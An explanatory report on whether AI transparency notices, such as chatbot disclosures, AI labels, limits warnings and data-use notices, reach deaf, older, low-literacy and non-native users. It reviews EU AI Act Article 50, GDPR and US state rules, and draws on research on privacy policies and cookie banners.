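# Whether AI transparency notices work for deaf, older, low-literacy and non-native users

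## What is an AI transparency notice, and what does it mean for one to work?

An AI transparency notice is any message that tells the public how AI is involved, what its limits are, or how an AI service uses data. Companies and public bodies put these notices on chatbots, phone lines, videos, news articles and sign-up screens, and most are a few words long.

An interaction notice is a message that a person is communicating with an AI system and not a human. For example, a chat window on a shop's website might open with "You are interacting with an AI system." The European Commission (2026) offers this wording as a model in its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. For phone lines and voice assistants, it suggests "This is an AI-powered assistant." The Commission regards the word "assistant" alone as too vague to be enough, and takes the same view of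 technical descriptions such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots).

The tag "AI-generated" on a TikTok video is an AI label, a mark or text showing that AI made or changed an image, video, sound or article. When TikTok announced the tag in *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023), it said such content can confuse or mislead viewers who do not know where it came from. Platforms word their labels differently. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) lists "AI Info" on Meta's services and "Altered or synthetic content" on YouTube. Viewers often have little other evidence of whether AI was used. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found no evidence that participants could reliably tell AI-generated faces from human-made ones by looking.

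Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini show a line below the chat saying that the assistant can make mistakes. This is a limits notice, a warning about what the AI may get wrong or what people should not use it for. Some limits notices are longer. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists wrong dates, invented citations and overconfident answers among the possible problems and encourages users to verify important information, but users have to look for the page.

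Finally, a sign-up screen includes the sentence "We may use your chats to train our models." This is a data-use notice, a statement of what an AI service collects, keeps, shares or trains on. *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (El Ali, Venkatraj and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of AI disclosure that includes data collection and data processing, so a data-use notice can count as AI disclosure as well as a privacy notice.

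The four kinds of notice call for different responses. A person who reads an interaction notice might ask for a human, and a person who reads an AI label might look at the video again with more suspicion. A limits notice is a reason to check the answer, and a data-use notice is a reason to decide what to type or whether to opt out. Lorrie Faith Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, a paper on why people fail at computer security tasks, distinguishes notices, which give people information for forming a judgment, from warnings, which alert them to act at once to avoid a hazard. Limits notices don't fit neatly into either category. They are meant to prevent harm, as warnings are, but they usually appear as a small permanent line that doesn't interrupt the user.

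### The steps between publishing a notice and using it

For a notice to work, it has to be present, and the person has to perceive it, read it, understand it, remember it when the need arises and act on it. This view comes from research on safety warnings. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) follows a warning from its source through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behavior, and points out that processing can stop at any stage. Cranor built her framework on that model. She separates understanding a message from knowing what to do about it, and both from remembering it later and recognizing a situation to which it applies.

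Notices often fail because they never appear. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited the mental health advice that 41 language models give to clinicians, caregivers and patients, and found that only 11% of 35,055 answers included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. Twenty-one of the models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. Whether two people with the same worry see a notice about the model's limits can therefore depend on which product they use.

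Users may overlook a notice even when it is displayed. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most users never looked for the lock icon that browsers display on secure websites. She also describes habituation, the tendency to stop noticing what one sees all the time, which is an obvious risk for a line that appears under every chat. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) raises the possibility that readers will scroll past detailed AI disclosures in news articles and take their presence alone as proof that the outlet is being open with them.

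People can read every word of a notice and still misunderstand it. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026), a summary of research for the EU's AI Office, reports that people often take "AI-generated" to mean that AI made the whole thing, even where a person did much of the work. Memory matters most for data-use notices, because users see the sentence about training at sign-up but need it months later, when they are about to type in a medical history.

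The last step is acting on the notice, and some people who understand it still don't. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. One respondent wanted to know how companies expected people to double-check. Another did not check because the point of using AI was speed and checking was "an extra step".

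Cranor notes that people may skip or repeat some of the steps. Sensible behavior is therefore weak evidence that a notice worked. Someone who has heard on the radio that chatbots invent facts can behave sensibly without reading the notice under the chat, and 70% of respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

### A worked example with invented figures

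The following invented figures illustrate how losses accumulate. Suppose 100 people are shown a notice about an AI's limits, and 70% of them notice it. Of those, 80% read it, 75% of the readers understand it, and 80% of those who understand it remember it when they need it. That means 70 people notice it, 56 read it, 42 understand it and about 34 remember it. Each step loses 30% or less of the people who reach it, but together the steps lose about two thirds of the audience before anyone can act on the notice.

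Each percentage refers only to the people who completed the previous step, which makes it easy to misread a study. A researcher who shows participants this notice, makes sure they read it and then asks them questions about it will report that 75% understood. In ordinary use, the figure would be 42%.

The benefit of better wording is also limited. Even if every reader understood the notice, about 45 people in 100 would remember it when they needed it, up from 34. The other 55 would still have missed, skipped or forgotten it.

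An average can also hide poor results in one group. Suppose that in one fifth of the audience only 40% of readers understand the notice, with the other steps unchanged. About 18 in 100 people in that group would complete every step. If 38 in 100 of everyone else do, the overall figure is still 34 in 100, and a company that looks only at the total will miss the problem.

### Where each group is most likely to drop out

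Researchers usually set the threshold for older adults at 60 or 65. Older adults are most likely to have trouble perceiving a notice and remembering it. Cranor points out that font size affects whether people notice a message and long-term memory affects whether they retain it, and eyesight and memory both tend to weaken with age. Older people may also need AI labels more. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants aged 18 to 24 correctly identified AI-written advertisements about 72% of the time, compared with about 55% for those aged 55 to 64. This greater need is only a plausible guess, because the youngest group was small and the experiment tested how well people spot AI, not how they read notices.

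People with low literacy have difficulty using written text for everyday tasks, in any language. They are likely to skip a dense paragraph because it looks like hard work. They may read a short notice but still not understand it.

Non-native readers are people reading in a language they learned after their first, whatever their education. Many will see the notice and read it carefully, so their main difficulty is understanding it, especially where it uses idioms. The sample notices Kelley and colleagues showed respondents include the phrases "Heads up!", "off the mark" and "in beta", which a language course may well never cover.

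In its broad sense, "deaf" covers everyone with hearing loss, whatever its degree or history. Many deaf people cannot perceive a spoken notice at the start of a phone call or in a video without captions. Deaf signers, whose main language is a sign language, may also have trouble understanding a written notice, because it is often in their second language.

These placements are expectations based on what each step requires of a person. Nobody has measured the full chain of steps for any of the four groups.

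The groups also overlap. For example, a 76-year-old bank customer moved from Turkey to Germany at 30, left school early and now wears hearing aids. The spoken notice on the bank's phone line is too fast and too faint. A text version would be in written German, which this customer has always found hard. A Turkish translation helps only if the customer reads Turkish comfortably, which someone who left school early may not. Fixing a notice at one step can make it fail at another, and a study that recruits "older adults" or "migrants" as separate populations will tend to miss people in this position.

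### Accessibility and comprehension

A notice is accessible if a person can perceive and operate it. For example, the text is large and dark enough to read, captions accompany the sound, and someone using only a keyboard can open and close the "AI Info" tag. A person comprehends a notice if they can correctly say what it means and what follows from it for them. YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label could satisfy every rule on contrast and captions and still confuse a reader who knows "synthetic" only as a word for fabric. A plainly worded notice can also be inaccessible if it is set in tiny, pale gray type.

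The main international standard for accessible websites, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, grades its criteria A, AA or AAA, with AAA the most demanding. In a summary by UW-Stout, a US university, identifying a page's language is an A criterion, while explaining unusual words, expanding abbreviations and offering an easier version of difficult text are all AAA. *Understanding SC 3.1.5 Reading Level (Level AAA)*, a guide from W3C, the consortium that writes the standard, sets the threshold at lower secondary education, above which a website should provide simpler text or supplementary content. A website can therefore meet every A and AA criterion with a notice that much of its audience cannot follow. By contrast, the European Commission counts information as clear only where people find it noticeable, easy to understand and accessible.

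### Tested and self-rated comprehension

Tested comprehension is what people show by answering questions or doing a task, while self-rated comprehension is their own statement that they understood. The two can differ widely. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 500 US adults on using chatbots for health information. On average, participants got about one of two questions about AI right. Those who had seen only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" rated their confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot for health at 3.97 out of 5. Among people who got no fuller explanation of the risks, those who understood the technology less reported more trust and more confidence. The two questions tested knowledge of AI in general, not of the notice, so the result is only indirect evidence about notices. It is still a good reason to distrust a survey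 that only asks people whether a notice was clear.

Liking a notice is also different from understanding it. Kelley and colleagues asked respondents to highlight the words they liked or found helpful and the words they did not. "Verify the results" drew about four favorable marks for every unfavorable one, and "AI can make mistakes" only one and a half. Those ratios could help a company choose a tone, but they don't show what respondents thought either sentence meant.

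### Direct and inferred evidence

Few researchers have tested how well members of these four groups understand AI transparency notices. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, for example, only 24 of the 500 participants were 65 or older, and at most eight had not finished high school. Everyone had to be able to read English and have a near-perfect record of completing tasks on Prolific, the online platform that supplied the participants. The demographic questions covered age, gender, ethnicity and education, so the results cannot show how deaf people or non-native readers fared. Kelley and colleagues, unlike many researchers, offered their survey in Spanish as well as English, but they asked about attitudes and habits and did not test comprehension.

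There is little research even on the broader question of what older adults know about AI. *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025) describes work on AI literacy in this group as "limited and preliminary". The people who frame the research questions are also not much like the four groups. El Ali and colleagues collected 149 questions about AI disclosure from two workshops, whose 16 participants were all students or researchers under 45.

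There is far more evidence on privacy policies, cookie banners and medical consent forms than on AI transparency notices. How well it applies to AI notices depends on the step, such as seeing the notice or understanding it. If older readers miss small gray print on a cookie banner, they will very probably miss it under a chatbot, because the print is the obstacle in both cases. But knowing what people think "cookies" are does little to predict how they will understand "AI-generated". A finding therefore counts as direct here only if it comes from a test of an AI transparency notice on members of the group in question. A conclusion based on another kind of notice or a different population counts as inferred, even if the inference is safe.

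## What does the law require of notices for these groups?

The main law on AI transparency notices is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. *Article 50*, published online by the European Commission, sets four duties. Two apply to providers, the companies or public bodies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. The other two apply to deployers, who use an AI system in their work.

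Providers of chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Interaction notices exist to meet this duty. Providers of systems that generate images, video, sound or text must also build in a mark that software can detect but most people will never come across. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026 to add it.

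Deployers must tell people when they use AI on biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer emotions or intentions or to sort people into groups such as age bands. They must also label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A newspaper does not have to label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Private individuals have no labeling duty, for example when they share a deepfake they made with family.

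Article 50 does not require companies to display notices about an AI system's limits, such as "AI can make mistakes", or about how they use people's data. The rules on personal data come from a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### What counts as clear

Under Article 50(5), the information must be clear and distinguishable, reach people no later than their first contact with the system or content, and meet "the applicable accessibility requirements". The European Commission explained these terms in non-binding guidelines published on July 20, 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

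The Commission defines information as distinguishable if people can easily tell it apart from what surrounds it. To be clear, information must also be easy to understand for specific groups, such as disabled people, who are foreseeably in the audience. A notice is not enough if people could easily miss it in normal use, for example because it appears only in the terms of use or under several layers of menus. A generic statement such as "Services on this website use AI" is also not enough, because customers cannot tell from it whether the chat window in front of them is one of those services.

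A chatbot user should see the notice at the start of each session. If people may join a video or broadcast partway through, a notice at the beginning is not enough, and the deployer should repeat it later where possible.

The Commission considers one prominent notice before the first exchange usually sufficient. However, it considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" in riskier contexts, and its examples include systems that interact with older people, disabled people and people with lower literacy. This is the most concrete protection the guidelines offer these groups, but the Commission does not specify how often a reminder should appear, or how a provider would know that a user has low literacy. It also warns against notices that users learn to ignore, the habituation problem that Cranor described for security warnings. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot has to weigh the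 need for reminders against the risk of habituation, with little information about what interval would suit a 75-year-old.

Providers must also design their systems to disclose that they are AI when a user asks, or when the conversation suggests that the user is confused about it. This may help someone who missed or misread the first notice more than a scheduled reminder would, because it comes when the question arises.

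The Commission recommends writing notices in plain language, with simplified text for children and people with lower digital literacy, and placing them close to the box where people type. It also recommends combining text, sound and visual cues. A tone at the start of a phone call is not enough by itself.

It is less certain which providers have to consider vulnerable groups. Under Recital 132, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the duty, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability to the extent that the system "is intended to interact with those groups as well" (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Commission also includes systems that are reasonably likely to interact with these groups, which covers any chatbot open to the general public. A provider wanting to do less could cite the recital's narrower wording.

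The four groups also get unequal attention. Age and disability appear in the recital, but lower literacy appears only in the guidelines. Neither names non-native readers, and the closest reference is to "linguistic factors" in the Commission's test of whether the use of AI is obvious.

### The average consumer

Article 50 lets a provider leave out the notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This person is the "average consumer" of EU consumer law, a standard courts have long used to decide whether advertising is misleading.

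The Commission divides the test into two steps. Providers first consider who is likely to use the system, which may be a wider public than they intended. They then consider how informed and observant an average member of that audience is. If the audience is likely to include older people, disabled people or minors, providers must assume that the average member is less informed and observant.

An AI assistant that reviews code for professional programmers needs no notice, because its users know what it is. A similar assistant on a pension fund's website does need one, because some of the fund's members are in their eighties, and someone who has only ever dealt with its staff by phone may mistake a fluent reply for a person's.

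Taken literally, a test based on the average member of the audience could overlook a minority. If one user in ten were over 80, the average would hardly change. The Commission deals with this by ruling out the exception where the public can use the system and that public includes vulnerable people for whom the use of AI is less obvious. It limits the exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. In practice, almost every chatbot open to the public needs an interaction notice.

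The average-consumer test therefore helps determine whether a notice is required, but not whether its wording is good enough. The wording must be easy to understand for the people concerned, including specific groups among them, which is a stricter standard on paper.

For deepfakes, the Commission expects deployers to consider the whole foreseeable audience rather than the average person. Content can count as a deepfake even if it would deceive only older viewers or those with lower digital and AI literacy. For example, if an AI-generated celebrity recommends a savings account in an advertisement, and most viewers would see through it but some older ones would not, the advertiser may well have to label it. Deployers only have to consider the audience they can foresee, so a company that shows a video only to paying subscribers does not have to plan for someone reposting it. This rule helps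 decide which content gets a label, but the viewers who are easiest to deceive may also be the least likely to understand the label.

### "Full understanding" and accessibility law

In its guidelines, the Commission asks providers whose systems may interact with vulnerable groups to adapt the notice and offer it in an accessible format, to ensure "the full understanding" of people in those groups. This sounds like a high standard, because a provider could hardly know it had succeeded without asking some of those people. But the Commission also states that Article 50 "does not impose distinct or additional accessibility requirements". Providers and deployers only have to check whether existing accessibility law covers their product and, if it does, comply with it.

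The Commission points to two EU directives. The Web Accessibility Directive covers the websites and apps of public bodies. The European Accessibility Act covers a list of consumer products and services, including phones, banking, e-books, passenger transport and online shops. The Act applies to products and services that companies place on the market or update after June 28, 2025, according to Digital Accessibility Centre's *The European Accessibility Act* (2024). Companies can claim an exception where compliance would fundamentally alter the product or be a disproportionate burden.

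Some AI systems, such as a free chatbot on a charity's website, may fall under neither directive. A deaf user could still argue that a notice the chatbot only speaks aloud is not "clear", because the Commission defines "clear" to include accessible. The provider could reply that Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements. The guidelines support both arguments, so a court would have to decide.

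Providers of high-risk AI systems should build in accessibility from the start, according to the Act's preamble as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. But the preamble refers them to the same two directives, and the EU has postponed the main group of high-risk rules to December 2027.

Annex I of the European Accessibility Act, available on EUR-Lex, requires companies to provide information about how a service works through more than one sense. A bank that announces its AI assistant by voice would also need to offer a version that deaf customers can read. Companies must use readable fonts and sufficient contrast, and must present the information "in an understandable way". The annex does not define "understandable" or give a method for checking it.

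Public bodies and companies can show that they comply with both directives by following a technical standard, EN 301 549. Ireland's National Disability Authority says the version in force dates from 2021 and builds on version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The Authority expects an updated version to take legal effect on December 16, 2026. AccessiWay's *AI Act Article 50 is live* (2026), a post by a company that sells accessibility audits, gives the required WCAG level as AA. The table shows where these rules mention a reading level or sign language.

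| Rule | Reading level | Sign language |
|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act, all covered services | "Understandable", with no level set | Not required |
| European Accessibility Act, consumer banking | No harder than B2 | Not required |
| European Accessibility Act, phones and similar devices with video | No level set | Picture sharp enough for signing |
| European Accessibility Act, services that give access to TV and video | No level set | Must pass on any interpretation that the broadcaster supplies |
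| WCAG, levels A and AA | No level set | Not required |
| WCAG, level AAA | Simpler version or extra help for text above lower secondary level | Interpretation of recorded speech in videos |

Banking is the only service with a binding limit on reading level, and the limit is high. It is B2, the fourth of six levels in the Common European Framework of Reference, the scale that language courses in Europe use. Germany generally requires B1, one level lower, for citizenship, so a bank there can lawfully write its AI notice at a level that some of its newly naturalized customers have never had to reach.

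None of these rules requires a company to publish an AI transparency notice in sign language. The WCAG criterion on interpretation is optional and covers speech in videos, not written notices. Deaf signers who find written German difficult get captions or on-screen text, which are also in written German.

According to AccessiWay, an AI notice that meets level AA must give any icon a text name that a screen reader can announce, and it cannot use color as the only signal. Keyboard users must be able to reach the notice, and its body text needs a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1. The company also warns against pop-ups that vanish after three seconds.

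Companies can also sign the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code on AI labels that helps them show they comply with Article 50. It does not cover interaction notices. About 190 organizations had signed by late July 2026, according to AccessiWay. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rules, lists what signatories that publish deepfakes must do. They must make labels on images and video accessible, for example through audio description, tactile cues, high contrast and screen reader support. Audio deepfakes need a short spoken disclaimer in plain language and, where there is a screen, a visual notice. These requirements are more specific than Article 50 and should help many deaf people, although Orrick's list does not include sign language.

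### Proof and enforcement in the EU

Under Article 50(1), a provider that wants to leave out the interaction notice has to demonstrate that the use of AI is obvious to its audience, but a provider that displays the notice does not have to demonstrate that anyone understood it. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, leaves providers that display a notice to choose adequate measures themselves, taking the guidelines into account.

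The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a comprehension test, but only for detection tools, which people have to seek out to check whether a piece of content carries an AI mark. Signatories must make a "user-based assessment" of these tools, which count as effective when people can access and understand the results. There is no pass mark, and panel studies of how well people understand the results are optional. The measure also does not specify who the users should be, so a company might try to satisfy it with a handful of its own employees. The EU's rules include no user assessment for the notice that everyone sees in the chat window.

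Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, do most of the enforcement. The Commission notes that anyone affected can complain to them. If an older customer mistook a chatbot for a human despite a notice and complained, the authority could examine whether people like that customer could easily understand the notice. Such complaints are probably the most likely way for regulators to get evidence of whether people understand the notices.

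Accessibility inspections are unlikely to produce such evidence. The European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* says that authorities use the technical standard to guide their checks. An inspector who follows the standard will check contrast and keyboard access but won't ask users what a notice means. Service providers also assess their own compliance with the European Accessibility Act and, according to the encyclopedia article *European Accessibility Act*, publish the result in their general terms and conditions or a similar document.

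Enforcement has been light in at least one country, Denmark. According to notes from a February 2026 meeting of the Nordic Accessibility Community Group (2026), the authority there was monitoring 86 websites through dialogue only and planned no active enforcement until the harmonized standards were in place. It also did not plan to challenge companies that claimed an undue burden.

### Data-use notices and the GDPR

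A chatbot provider may have to give users information about their personal data as well as an interaction notice, because the notice does not replace that information. Article 12 of the GDPR requires organizations to give the information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language. This requirement applies particularly to information for children, but the article does not mention older people, disabled people or people with low literacy. Organizations may give the information orally if someone asks, which could help people who struggle with text.

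The EU's data protection authorities explained these terms in their 2018 transparency guidelines, published under the name Article 29 Working Party and endorsed by its successor, the European Data Protection Board. They define "intelligible" as understandable to an average member of the intended audience. Unlike in Article 50, the wording is therefore judged by what the average member would understand, so a notice could meet this definition even if many customers with low literacy could not follow it. The authorities add that organizations should take into account the needs of vulnerable people, including disabled people, if they know such people use their service.

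"Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679" advises against words such as "may" and "might", and lists "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of poor wording. A sign-up notice that says "We may use your chats to train our models" has the same flaw, because readers cannot tell from it whether the company will train on their chats.

When organizations are unsure whether people will understand a notice, the authorities suggest, but do not require, user panels and readability testing. However, the GDPR requires organizations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a regulator can ask a company how it knows that its notice is intelligible. The company might answer with a user study, but it might also offer only a readability score or a lawyer's review. Even so, this requirement comes closer to a duty to show that people understand a notice than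 anything in Article 50.

### Rules in US states

In the United States, state chatbot laws mainly regulate whether and when a notice appears. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also provide a reminder at least every three hours, but the law has no equivalent requirement for older users.

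New York's law on AI companions requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues, whatever the user's age. The operator can give it "verbally or in writing". Read literally, this allows a notice that is only spoken, which many deaf users would miss. Neither state's chatbot law sets a reading level.

State rules on privacy and automated decisions are more specific about format. California's privacy regulations require businesses to use plain, straightforward language and avoid jargon. Online notices must follow recognized accessibility standards such as WCAG, and businesses must offer notices in the languages they normally use for contracts and other consumer information. From January 1, 2027, these requirements will also apply to the notices businesses must give before using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about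 jobs or loans.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI similarly required notices to be in plain language, in the languages the company ordinarily uses with consumers, and in a format accessible to disabled people. Legislators have revisited the law more than once since, so the 2024 text is better evidence of what a state can require than of what companies must do now. That version let companies comply without asking consumers whether they understood the notice.

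## Do people understand privacy policies, cookie banners and AI data-use notices?

Data-use notices are part of a system called notice and consent. A company publishes an account of what it does with people's data, people agree to it, and the law treats their agreement as informed. An opt-in rule requires people to do something to agree, such as press a button, while an opt-out rule counts them as having agreed until they object. *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of a US survey, likens the system to informed consent in medicine. Patients should understand what a doctor recommends, and the possible benefits and risks, before they agree, so the comparison holds only if people understand the notice.

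In the EU and the UK, companies do not always need consent to use personal data, because the GDPR recognizes other legal grounds. In 2025, for example, Meta began training AI on the public posts of adults in the EU without asking for their consent. It notified users and offered an objection form. Users who did not understand the notice had no reason to look for the form, so Meta could use their posts just as if they had agreed.

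Researchers have tested notice and consent for about two decades, mostly with website privacy policies and cookie banners that did not concern AI. The participants were mostly students or members of the general public. We therefore have to infer from these studies how AI notices work, and how notices work for deaf, older, low-literacy and non-native users. One study did test a chatbot's data-use notice, but its participants were also from the general public.

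### The time it takes to read

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would need to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year. The policies of the 75 most popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words per minute. From audience data, the authors estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all the policies would therefore take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which does not match its own table.)

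Few people read a policy word for word, so McDonald and Cranor also timed skimming. They gave 212 people one of six policies and first asked them to find the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines. This took about six minutes, which comes to 154 hours a year for someone who skims the policy of every site they visit.

The number of websites is the weakest part of the estimate, because McDonald and Cranor had to extrapolate it from weekly and monthly figures. The reading speed matters more here. They used a typical speed for people with a high school education. Someone who reads half as fast, as many people do in a second language, would need about 490 hours.

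Someone who uses two chatbots has only two main policies to read, which would take 20 minutes at McDonald and Cranor's reading speed. Lack of time therefore cannot be the whole reason people skip them.

People also skip policies when they have only one service to think about. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 participants to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. At an average reading speed, its privacy policy would have taken about 30 minutes to read and its terms of service about 15 minutes. 74% of participants skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, long enough to read about 300 of its roughly 8,000 words.

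All participants had to go through NameDrop's terms of service, which they read for an average of 51 seconds. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency. 93% of participants agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses. Those who declined had spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms, which may mean that reading made people refuse, or that cautious people both read more and refuse more.

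The participants were undergraduates from one large communication class in the eastern United States, according to PCWorld, and the researchers told them that their university was working with NameDrop, which may have led some to trust the site. But they were also young and read well enough to study at a university, so the difficulty of the text is unlikely to explain the result. Most gave up on the policy before understanding it mattered. The experiment cannot show how much of a policy an 80-year-old or a slow reader would get through.

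### What people think a privacy policy is

In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Can't Consent* (2023), Joseph Turow and colleagues tested what people know before they open any policy. In fall 2022, they asked a nationally representative sample of 2,014 US adults whether 17 statements about the internet and the commercial use of data were true or false. According to infoDOCKET (2023), 77% got nine or fewer right, while random guessing would average 8.5. Only one person in the sample earned an A.

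The most important result for notices is that 56% did not understand the term "privacy policy". Many thought it meant a company would not share their data with third parties without permission. In fact, many privacy policies exist to tell visitors that the company can share or sell the data it collects.

Researchers who test medicine leaflets call it critical confusion when a person understands a message as the opposite of what it means, or in a way that leads to harm. Here, the title "privacy policy" alone can cause it. This confusion may also partly explain why people skip the policies, since a person who takes the title as a promise of privacy has little reason to check the details.

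Turow and colleagues' sample is much better than a single class of students, but their questions tested background knowledge, not whether people could understand a particular notice in front of them. The questions were also about US practices, and companies have more freedom to share data there than in the EU, so a German who holds the same belief about privacy policies is less wrong, though still wrong in many cases.

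### How the layout of a cookie banner changes the answer

Cookies are small files that websites store in the browser, and many of them let advertisers follow people from site to site. Websites in the EU and the UK generally have to ask before storing cookies the service does not need, so they display a banner. Banners are much shorter than privacy policies and prompt an immediate decision, so they are a useful comparison for the short notices in AI products.

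In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues published three field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to interact with a banner in the lower left part of the screen than with one elsewhere. More of them accepted tracking when they had a simple choice between yes and no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Designs that steered visitors toward accepting, for example by highlighting the "accept" button, also had a large effect.

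In 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues reported on 680 cookie consent banners from the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. Only 11.8% met the minimum conditions that the researchers derived from European law. They then tested eight common designs on 40 people. Removing the opt-out button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed controls on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

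The experiment was small, but the effect was large. Removing a button did not change the tracking or teach anyone anything about it. If a fifth of people change their answer because of where a button is, their answers are not good evidence of what they understood. A company's report that 90% of its users accepted a notice is therefore weak evidence that they understood it.

Hana Habib and colleagues tested 12 cookie banner designs in an experiment published in 2022. The 1,109 participants each shopped on a mock website with one of the banners, then answered questions about the experience. The design that did best on several measures blocked the page until the person chose, listed the cookie options in the banner itself, and kept a button on the page for changing the decision later. The button is the feature most relevant to AI services, because it helps people who understand the notice only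 after they have answered it.

Many cookie banners make refusing harder than accepting. For *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) sent an automated browser to 3,000 websites in May 2026. It reached 2,061 of them and found a banner on 1,058. A third of the banners gave visitors no direct way to refuse, and another 17% let them refuse but made the accept button more prominent.

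Accepting or refusing cookies affects how much tracking occurs. Websites with banners sent an average of 43 requests to known trackers before the browser interacted with the banner, 219 after it accepted and 45 after it refused. Refusing worked fairly well at limiting tracking but did not stop it, and on 62% of the websites where the browser could refuse, tracker requests rose at least slightly from their initial level.

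In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to its cookie consent rules as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Websites would have to let people refuse with a single click, wait six months after a refusal before asking again, and respect preferences that people set once in their browser. A browser setting would spare slow readers hundreds of separate decisions, but they would have to understand it well. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) describe the existing EU directive as still in force, with consent required for all non-essential cookies. The UK relaxed its rules in February 2026. Websites there no longer need consent for some low-risk uses, such as measuring how people use a service to improve it, but they must still explain these uses and let people opt out.

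### Banners that pass the test and still fail users

Two audits have checked how accessible cookie banners are to blind and low-vision people, many of whom use screen readers. This software reads a page aloud from top to bottom and lets the user jump between headings, links and buttons. The audits do not directly cover deaf, older, low-literacy or non-native users, although many older people have poor sight. They are useful here mainly because they compare official measures of accessibility with what a screen reader does.

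In *Invisible, Unreadable, and Inaudible Cookie Notices*, Clarke, Mehrnezhad and Toreini (2023) tested 46 of the UK's most popular websites, 35 of which had a cookie banner. They listened to each banner with NVDA, a free screen reader, and JAWS, a paid one. Clarke and Mehrnezhad then automated the NVDA test for the 1,058 banners in their 2026 study. The table shows the share of banners that passed.

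| Check | 2023, NVDA | 2023, JAWS | 2026, NVDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen reader can read the banner | 83% | 97% | 95% |
| It reads the banner at or near the start of the page | 57% | 63% | 39% |
| People can use the banner with a keyboard | 77% | 83% | 93% |
| A button or link makes sense on its own | 14% | 31% | 42% |
| The banner has a title | 54% | 54% | 37% |

The 2026 audit included many less popular websites and used an automated tool for checking, so the columns do not show a trend. Both audits suggest that a screen reader can usually read the banner, but people often cannot tell that it is there or what its buttons do. On half of the websites in the 2026 study, a screen reader had to read more than 100 words before the first mention of cookies. Many buttons had labels such as "Accept" or "I agree" that did not mention cookies, data or tracking, so someone who jumps from button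 to button does not hear what they are agreeing to.

Standard accessibility checks miss many of the problems with cookie banners. Clarke and colleagues also ran Google's automated checker, Lighthouse, which scores a page out of 100. PayPal's website scored 100, but screen-reader users heard the body of the page before the cookie banner, so they could easily miss it. The average score was 89, even though the screen reader NVDA could not read six of the 35 banners at all. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require links to make sense on their own only at the strictest level, AAA, so companies that aim for level AA do not have to meet that requirement.

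Legally compliant banners could also be hard to use. Clarke and Mehrnezhad classified a banner as compliant if people could refuse directly and the design did not favor accepting. Compliant banners did better than non-compliant ones on keyboard use (98% against 88%) and clear buttons (54% against 31%), but not on how early the screen reader reached them (39% against 40%).

The 2026 study also found a link between poor accessibility and tracking. After the browser refused cookies, websites with unclear buttons sent a median of 24 tracker requests, compared with 16 for websites with clear ones. Websites that buried the banner sent 22, compared with 16 for those that didn't. The effects were small, and a missing title made no significant difference. The most likely explanation is that companies that neglect accessibility also neglect privacy, not that unclear buttons cause tracking. Either way,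 the people who find it hardest to refuse cookies tend to get slightly less protection when they do refuse.

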